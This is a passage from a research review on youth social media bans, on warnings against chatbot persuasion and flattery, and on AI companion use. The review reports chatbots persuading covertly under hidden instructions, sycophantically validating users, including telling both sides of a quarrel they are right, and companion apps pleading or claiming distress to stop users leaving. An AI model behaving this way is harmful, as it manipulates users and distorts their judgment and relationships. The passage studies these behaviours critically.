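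The public health researcher Amrit Kaur Purba similarly wrote in a commentary on the Newcastle study that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one" (Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*). Stronger checks can have an effect. Barnes and colleagues note that visits to pornographic websites in the UK fell by 30% to 50% after the sites had to verify ages, even though VPN subscriptions surged. But teenagers may try harder to get back onto Snapchat than onto a pornographic site, because they use Snapchat with their friends.

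Supporters shouldn't blame every failure on enforcement, though. If platforms can't identify fifteen-year-olds without checking everyone's documents, or if parents keep helping their children back in, the age limit a country actually gets will be one that many children get around. A fair test would set a target in advance, such as fewer than 10% of under-16s having accounts, and measure wellbeing once a country has met it.

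### The argument in Australia

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that "big tech are not doing enough to comply". Supporters of the age limit can also point to shifting attitudes and steady backing from about two-thirds of parents. They reasonably argue that the benefit would appear only after several years, because a fifteen-year-old in 2026 lost an account she had already built her social life around, while a nine-year-old may never open one.

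In November 2026 Australia's High Court heard challenges to the country's social media ban for children from the online forum Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project. Both argue that the law interferes with political communication, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). The mother of a teenager who was once a plaintiff fears that young people will reach 16 without learning to recognise dangers online. No study has tested this, but strict rules at home raise the same worry about lost practice.

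The government responded to the weak results in June by announcing plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence from platforms and app stores. Stanciuc reports that by October the regulator was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but had not filed one as of 20 October. The platforms say they are complying. Meta has removed more than 750,000 accounts and wants the phone's operating system or app store to check age once for all apps.

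### South Korea's midnight shutdown

From November 2011, South Korea's narrower "shutdown law" made companies block under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6am. Players registered with a national identity number, so companies could check ages far more easily than Australian platforms can. But children borrowed their parents' numbers or switched to mobile games, which the law did not cover in practice.

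Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare adolescents covered by the law with older ones. Internet use fell slightly more in the younger group in 2012, but the difference did not last, and the team called the effect on internet use practically insignificant. Total internet use is an imprecise measure of a law about night-time gaming, since a boy who stopped playing at midnight could watch videos instead, although a parent who wants him asleep would also consider that a failure.

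South Korea's government announced in August 2021 that it would repeal the law, which ended at the start of 2022. By then, much of the gaming had moved to phones. The country kept a second scheme that lets families ask a games company to block a child's account at hours they choose.

### China's limits on playing time

In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10pm and 8am. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts. Heavy play, meaning at least four hours a day on six days a week, did not become less common. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule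 as before, an increase the team had decided in advance to treat as too small to matter.

The study used logged hours, which avoids the problems of self-report, but its data don't include players' ages. If a tenth of heavy players were under 18 and all of them had obeyed the rule, heavy play would have fallen by only a tenth, and a small rise among adults would have hidden the drop. The study is therefore good evidence that the rule did not greatly change gaming in China overall, but only weak evidence of how it affected children.

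Since September 2021, China has allowed minors to play online games only from 8pm to 9pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of playing time on its games there fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. This drop of nearly 90% is far larger than Australia has achieved, and shows that a company can shut out accounts it knows belong to children.

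Playtime recorded on minors' accounts doesn't show how much children play, because a child who uses a grandparent's account is counted as an adult. Some children also rented adult accounts. Tencent took action against rental sites and used facial recognition to catch children on adult accounts, but a parent can pass the face check for a child. In 2022 the China Game Industry Group Committee, an industry body with ties to the regulator, reported that more than 75% of minors played for less than three hours a week. Even by this favourable account, up to a quarter played for three hours or more, and the rule allows only three hours in an ordinary week.

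### Parents as the last way in

The easiest way for children to evade an age limit or curfew depends on how well the platform checks ages. In Australia, half of the children with accounts had never faced a check, and only about a tenth needed a parent's help. In South Korea and China, where companies tied accounts to official identities, a child needed an adult's ID number, account or face to get around the rules. If Australian platforms tighten their checks, more children will probably turn to their families. Bursztyn's team already found that 22% of children still on the platforms had help from a parent, older sibling or other adult setting up a new account.

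The state, unlike a family, can therefore make it expensive for a company to ignore a child's age, and only the platform can act on that age across millions of accounts. But neither controls whether a father lends his child his login, and Meta's proposal for a single age check on the phone would rely on parents entering the child's real age during setup. A law also doesn't take the tablet out of the bedroom, so a household curfew is still useful. The drop in Australian parents' awareness suggests that some may have become less involved just when their help was needed to make the law work.

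## Experiments on warnings and lessons against chatbot persuasion

Phone bans and age limits reduce children's exposure to a product, but a chatbot can change someone's mind in a single conversation, so researchers have begun to test whether a warning or a short lesson helps people resist it. In political conversations, adults who learned beforehand that a chatbot might have a motive or a bias changed their views by roughly a quarter to a half less than those who had not. Warnings that a chatbot flatters its users lowered people's trust in it but did not clearly weaken the effect of the flattery.

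### How far one conversation moves people

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changed survey answers because people gave money.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

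That is fairly reassuring about hidden nudging, at least on a topic that people may not often raise with a chatbot. A conversation devoted to one question seems to be the bigger threat. It is also easier to warn people about, because it has a clear beginning. But open persuasion still produced a 21-point shift, which suggests that people can expect an attempt to persuade them and still be swayed.

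### Why knowing the aim might help

In theory, a warning changes how people respond to an argument. A woman who asks a chatbot about rent control might take its figures as the whole picture. If she is warned that somebody has instructed it to turn her against rent control, she may wonder which figures it left out and think of her own objections. Psychologists call this awareness of other people's tactics persuasion knowledge. Some people also stick to their view simply because they dislike being pushed, which is known as reactance.

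If the theory is right, a warning should help only when it gives people new information. Customers already know that a car dealer wants to sell cars, so a sign reminding them of this would not protect them. Warnings also require less effort from people than inoculation, which has them practise on a weakened example.

### "This is an AI"

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label in the week before the rule took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because an earlier experiment had shifted people's views on them. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. Participants knew only that the conversation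 was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

One group saw no label. A second saw a card marking the chatbot as AI and a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out any difference of more than 3.7 points. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked, 98% to 99% of every group knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

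Among people who read the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. They reported arguing back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they did not resist by giving up. But everyone had to complete at least two rounds, and in real life some people would presumably have closed the window as soon as they read the card.

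The disclosure seemed to reduce persuasion on all 60 issues, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average.

People who had just read that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and to hide it still moved by six points, so disclosure protects them only partly. It also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A law might make political campaigns comply, but fraudsters will not disclose their instructions.

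### A warning that anyone could give

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present only one side of an issue. A parent or teacher could give this warning because it doesn't require the chatbot's owner to reveal anything.

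The researchers ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with a chatbot that used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

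The warning reduced the shift in people's views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, where the result was only borderline significant. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, and their views shifted 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning. The extra detail made no detectable difference, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest one.

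Orchinik and Rand summarise all this as a 48.1% reduction in persuasion. They also report that people without a warning shifted by 8.42 points and that the warning reduced the shift by 2.06 points on average, which is a reduction of only about 24%. Both percentages come from the same experiments, and an invented example with two topics shows how they can differ.

| | Shift without warning | Shift with warning | Points prevented | Reduction |
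|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Topic B | 15 | 12 | 3 | 20% |
| Average | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 45% |

The average of the two percentages is 45%, but the warning prevented only 2.2 of 8.5 points, or 26%. The average percentage gives topics A and B equal weight, even though hardly anyone changed their mind on topic A. Orchinik and Rand likewise calculated a percentage for each of 32 combinations of topic, warning and persuasion style, then averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They averaged the points separately.

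The 48% is therefore an estimate of how much the warning shrinks the shift in a typical case, while the 24% is an estimate of how much of all the movement it prevents. Neither is very certain, because the margin of error around the 8.42 points runs from 0.5 to 16.3, so almost any percentage calculated from it is possible. Some of the 8.42 points may also not be persuasion, since the chatbot argued against most people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time anyway.

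The margin of error around the 48%, by contrast, looks too narrow. It runs from 37% to 60%, while the margin around the 2.06 points runs from 0.7 to 3.4. Percentages can be more precise than points if a warning removes a similar share of the shift on every topic. But this method may have given extra weight to topics where the warned group happened to move little, which would make the warning look better than it is. A reduction of half is still believable, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found one in a single large experiment that needed no pooling.

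### When the chatbot seems to be on the other side

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic claim they believed but most academic economists reject, such as that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade participants of the economists' view while staying truthful.

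Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. In a stronger version, they also read about the political donations of Sam Altman, head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party. The stronger message reduced persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%) and the weaker one by 23%. Among participants who read no message, 34.4% gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger message.

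The transcripts give some idea of how people resisted. Those who had read the stronger message wrote and argued more, with no sign that they had simply stopped listening. This matches what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported about themselves.

Another group read a balanced notice saying that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word. The notice had no effect. Many chatbots display a similar reminder that they can make mistakes. It probably does little against persuasion, because it describes a flaw without suggesting that anyone gains from it.

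### Fifteen minutes as a language model

A lesson might do more than a warning if people learn why chatbots produce persuasive text. In LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes, people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, imitate sample answers, and then choose between acceptable answers by which earns the higher reward. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to a video about the history of AI.

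Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without giving a reason, or steered them towards certain hotels. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which is a smaller reduction in probability. In the control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot that gave no reason. If the tutorial worked equally well in that scenario, it would have reduced this to about 22%.

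This result is promising, but the trial was small, and the margin of error runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. The participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money, so they may have responded differently than they would to a real swindle.

It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. The tutorial included examples of manipulation and had people produce persuasive messages about losing weight, so it may have worked by warning people and giving them some practice. If so, the material on how models learn could be less important than it seems.

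### What flattery does to judgment

Sycophantic chatbots can influence people by confirming what they already think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

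The preprint version, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests a possible reason. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that when models heard both sides of a moral conflict separately, they sided with whichever party was asking in 48% of cases, so the same chatbot could tell each of two quarrelling sisters that she was right.

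Flattery can also affect political views and practical work. In an experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues, listed in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Saboteurs* that such chatbots misled novices trying to solve problems.

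### Labels on a sycophantic chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels protect people from the influence of sycophantic chatbots. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives, such as one about leaving somebody out, with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label, another saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw the same warning with an added statement that this had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

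The plain AI label again had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. People also found it less objective and were less inclined to use it again, but they felt just as understood and cared for. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09, which could be due to chance, and their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed.

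The evidence that the strongest warning had no useful effect is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict than for belief in being right. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. For willingness to repair, the margin of error around the warning's effect reaches only 0.09, so the warning almost certainly did nothing useful. For belief in being right, it reaches 0.20, so a useful effect is still possible. The estimated effect on that belief, 0.09, is also not far below the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity, which the team counts as a real change.

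The trial had no group with a neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much the flattery affected people or what share of that effect the labels removed.

### The split in common units

These experiments seem to show that warnings work against political persuasion but not against flattery. The table gives the results in standard deviations, and higher figures mean more protection.

| What people learned about the chatbot | Trial | Protection |
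|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0.00 |
| It has orders to persuade you and hide it | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0.25 |
| It may have motives to persuade you | Orchinik and Rand | About 0.08 |
| It may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.02 |
| It leans towards the party you oppose | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| It may agree with you when you are wrong | Ibrahim and colleagues | 0.08 to 0.09 (being right), −0.01 to 0.06 (making amends) |

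The figure for Orchinik and Rand assumes that people's answers varied about as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. If so, the warning that halved political persuasion gave about as much protection as the label that did not reliably reduce people's belief that they were right. The results look different partly because of how the researchers expressed them, since two points is a large share of a small shift.

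Some of the difference in results is probably real, though. The strongest political warnings had effects of 0.2 or more. Nothing in the flattery trial came close, although its margins of error don't entirely rule out an effect that large.

### Why flattery may be harder to resist

In the political experiments, people answered the arguments they were given with arguments of their own. Flattery is different because it gives people no opposing view to answer. A man told that he was right to skip his brother's wedding, for example, would have to argue against himself. The labels also didn't change how understood people felt, so they wouldn't have reduced any influence that works through that feeling.

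A 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, also supports this explanation. Warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident, even in political discussions, which suggests that the flattery mattered more than the topic.

The chatbot's apparent motive could also explain the difference. The political warnings that worked described the chatbot as having a goal or being on the opposing side, while the labels about flattery described a habit without giving a reason for it. A chatbot that agrees with its user looks like a friend, and people have less reason to be on guard with friends. If motive matters, a better label would explain that a company may profit when its chatbot pleases people. A message about companies' tricks did motivate teenagers in Galla's experiments on social media, but none of these chatbot trials tested such a message.

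A third possibility is that people resist only the influence they notice. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes research in which users relied on a sycophantic chatbot's wrong advice, often without recognising the problem. But noticing can't be enough, because the labels made people see the chatbot as less objective and still didn't much change how willing they were to make amends. Perhaps they accepted that the chatbot flatters other users but thought it happened to be right in their own case, a tendency Ibrahim and colleagues also mention.

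The difference between argument and flattery is the explanation that best fits the results, but no experiment has tested it on its own. A fair test would show everyone the same kind of warning, then have some people talk with a chatbot that argues and others with one that flatters. It would also need neutral chatbots, so that researchers knew how much influence the warning could remove.

### Asking instead of telling

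Users can also reduce the flattery itself by changing how they write to the chatbot. In *Ask don't tell* (2026), Dubois and three co-authors found that models were much more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question. Sycophancy also increased with the certainty users expressed and was higher when they wrote in the first person.

A teenager who writes "I'm certain my friend was wrong to tell my mum" is likely to get more agreement than one who asks "Was it wrong for a friend to tell someone's mum?" In work published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), researchers had the model turn statements into questions before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and AISI presents it as a straightforward strategy.

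This habit is easy for a family to adopt and is probably the most practical advice in this research. But the team measured the models' answers, not whether users judged their situations any better. The habit also depends on people wanting an honest answer, and someone who has just had a furious argument may want an ally instead. It would do little against a chatbot instructed to persuade.

Koyuturk and colleagues came closer to testing such habits on people. They asked 60 adults with little chatbot experience to rank items by their survival value in four imaginary emergencies, two before a short training and two after. Each time, participants made their own list, discussed it with a chatbot and submitted a final version. Everyone watched a video that covered sycophancy. Then 32 people learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence, while the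 other 28 learned general tips for writing clear prompts.

For every four items on a person's first list that experts would not have chosen, the chatbot's list contained about one more wrong item on average. The special training did not reduce the share of people's errors that reappeared in the chatbot's advice, and the final lists of the group that received it were no more accurate than the other group's.

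The training did reduce the most literal copying. The odds that the chatbot would repeat a user's wrong item in exactly the same position were 74% lower than in the group that learned general tips. This result is uncertain because the trial was small and, on a related measure, the chatbot had copied the specially trained group more to begin with. Because everyone watched the video, the trial also can't show whether general AI literacy is better than nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which Puppart and Aru did test a short literacy lesson. The lesson did not reduce people's reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

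### Users prefer the chatbot that agrees

Companies could spare users the effort by giving their chatbots different standing instructions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary version of one model with a version told to put accuracy before agreement. On a standard test, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time and the accuracy-first version 54.8%. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 59.6% for the ordinary version, 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, and 8.7% for a version told to agree as much as possible.

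The team then had 200 people discuss policies and 198 revise emails with one of four versions of the chatbot. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not improve its ratings, perhaps because the ordinary version was already agreeable enough.

The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of people's emails. Each task had only about 50 people per version, so the study could have missed all but fairly large differences. People who talked with the accuracy-first chatbot were more likely to become less confident in their opinions, which may be useful when the opinion is poorly founded.

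These ratings give companies a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. They also make it harder for a parent to rely on an instruction to put accuracy first, because a child who finds the chatbot disrespectful can open another one.

### Resisting good advice

Ideally, people would resist bad persuasion and still accept good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was truthfully explaining what most economists think, so the people who resisted it ended up further from the expert view. The messages also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A child who learned to resist every chatbot would miss out on useful corrections, such as to a wrong answer in her chemistry homework.

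Such corrections can work. About a third of the people who had read nothing about bias gave up their mistaken economic belief after three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT. Research that Orchinik and Rand cite also found that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

Fan and colleagues see some signs that the LLMimic tutorial taught people to tell good persuasion from bad. Participants who took it rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, and those who agreed to donate to the charity gave more than donors in the control group. But a smaller share of the tutorial group agreed to donate. The comparison of amounts also includes only people who agreed, and the tutorial may have affected who did. On balance, the tutorial seems to have made people harder to persuade for any purpose, as the team acknowledges.

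Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. That is encouraging, but a trust questionnaire is only an indirect measure of whether people who saw the warning would also reject balanced advice. The experiments could not test this directly because they had no chatbot that gave such advice. The Instagram poll on manipulation also lacked this check.

### Adults in a single session

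The warning experiments all tested adults, and each covered a single conversation, with the warning immediately before it or on screen throughout. Children may know less about how persuasion works, in which case they could learn more from a warning. But they may also find it harder to think of counterarguments, which is how the adults seem to have resisted. These experiments don't show whether warnings would help children more or less than adults, although legislators are considering chatbot warning labels especially to protect minors, according to Ibrahim and colleagues.

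A school lesson would have to still work weeks later, without a banner on the screen. The effect of the inoculation game wore off within nine days, so a single talk about persuasive chatbots in September will probably not help much by October. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to warnings that stay on screen, just as most people no longer read cookie notices.

The participants had also only just started using the chatbot they were judging. A teenager who has confided in the same AI companion every night for months has far more reason to trust it over a warning banner.

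## Studies of supervising, limiting and giving up AI chatbots in daily life

In a trial with 625 adults, two weeks without AI assistants made people slightly less lonely but did not clearly improve their mood. Trials in which adults used a chatbot for three or four weeks found little or no effect on their social lives. Parents mostly restrict chatbots or check what their children write, so they miss much of what teenagers use them for.

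### How companions respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections of chats, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the app can try to keep them in the conversation before they close it.

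The team tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply contained an emotional appeal to stay.

| App | Replies with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
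| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The team's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. Across all six apps, the figure would be 31%.

The most common appeal suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A human friend might say the same, and not everyone would call it manipulation. Even excluding those replies, about a quarter of the answers from the other five apps contained an appeal. Some companions claimed they would suffer, some hinted at a secret, and some acted out grabbing the user by the arm.

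The audit can't show that the companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably act jealous. But Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never produced replies that pressured the user to stay, so companion apps can evidently be built without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the appeals work. They had 1,161 adults talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes, send a farewell and receive one of six replies. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The averages for the other appeals ranged from 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment or guilt, explained the extra messages. The team also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing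 after an appeal. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute is not much, but these people had only just started using the chatbot. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the lead researcher, De Freitas, proposes that companions keep long-term users coming back in two ways. Users turn to the companion for comfort, as they would to a trusted person, and they feel responsible for it when it claims to be in distress.

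Fair evidence supports the first part. Replika users in one survey felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. The second part is less certain. In the experiment, the plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people for the shortest time of the five appeals. Guilt may take months to build up, and De Freitas predicts that such pleas work better on people who are already attached, but this has yet to be tested.

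### About a third of young people

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may also be more likely to use AI this way.

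The Christian youth organisation Young Life surveyed young people in 11 countries and found that a similar share, more than a third, had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives (Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026)).

OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. An earlier Common Sense survey, from 2025, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion, but only 13% used one daily. Wording probably explains much of the gap between 72% and Gallup's 33%, since trying an app once is different from treating it as a companion.

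### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

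Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also met more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (by 0.10). They didn't work noticeably longer or shorter hours. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

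Few of these people treated ChatGPT as a friend. Among them, 84% used it most often for work or other practical tasks, and only 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people ask a chatbot for things they would otherwise ask somebody else for. Without ChatGPT, some participants asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues.

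That explanation is plausible, and it would apply to a child who asks ChatGPT instead of her father for help with homework. But only 8% of the two-week group's written comments mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

The trial also has several weaknesses:

- The two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group $5.71. People who have accepted $80 to give something up may feel they ought to report a benefit.
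- By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. When the team adjusted for this, the estimates were similar, but no adjustment can account for reasons that nobody recorded.
- Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group complied fully, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The extension worked only in the Chrome browser, so a participant could have used another company's chatbot on a phone without the team noticing. Both problems would make the effect look smaller than it is.

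The rise from 0.10 to 0.16 does not show that the benefit grew. Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, and judging by the reported significance level, the later figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.30. At follow-up, the two-week group also reported using AI much less than the others, but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no clear difference between the groups. Either the records were too variable to show the change, or people overstated it, and there are no similar records for checking what they reported about loneliness.

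The trial was also too small to show whether mood changed. At follow-up, the estimated gain in emotional state was 0.08, slightly more than adults gained from leaving Facebook in 2020, but it could be due to chance.

The experiment gives decent evidence that ordinary AI use replaces a little human contact among adults who are willing to stop using it for money, but only weak evidence that the same is true of teenagers who use AI companions.

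### What weeks of regular use do

Other trials ask people to use a chatbot rather than give one up. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished the 21 days, the two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

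With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.45 or larger, so it doesn't contradict the effect of 0.10 in the deactivation experiment. Adding ten minutes of Replika to a new user's day is also not the reverse of taking ChatGPT away from someone who has relied on it for a year. In the deactivation experiment, people with older accounts gained more from stopping.

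People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly good effects on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be cause for concern. But the same people's scores on a separate scale of social health were no different, so the finding may reflect what they believed more than how they got on with their families.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In the trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the team adjusted for their starting levels.

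The team did not randomise how long people talked, though, so growing loneliness may have led to longer chats. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how ChatGPT affected the average person. Fang and colleagues did randomise the type of chatbot and the topic, which had small and mixed effects. People who had to discuss personal matters became very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Four of the researchers were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

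In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of flattery in a three-week trial. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did. By the end of the study, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

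The likely reason is that participants felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap in favor of people was 0.13 points with the sycophantic chatbot and 0.56 points with the neutral one. The team also tested another explanation, that flattery turns users against the person they are complaining about. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make users blame that person more.

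The team had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication before families rely on it. If it holds, a parent who tracks only how often a child sees friends would miss the problem.

People can also become attached quickly. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 adults who talked with a chatbot about their feelings or social lives for ten minutes a day for five weeks with 60 others who carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group. Prior attachment is unlikely to explain the rise, because the researchers had asked this group to use the chatbot this way. However, the study was small, dates from 2024 and lost a quarter of its participants.

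In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, though the relief did not build up over a week. In another trial, texting a randomly chosen student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. A parent who takes away a companion may therefore be removing something that helps briefly, and could offer something better, such as regular contact with peers.

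### What parents notice

In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 from forums for parents, all about young people and AI companions.

| | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or unsuitable content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
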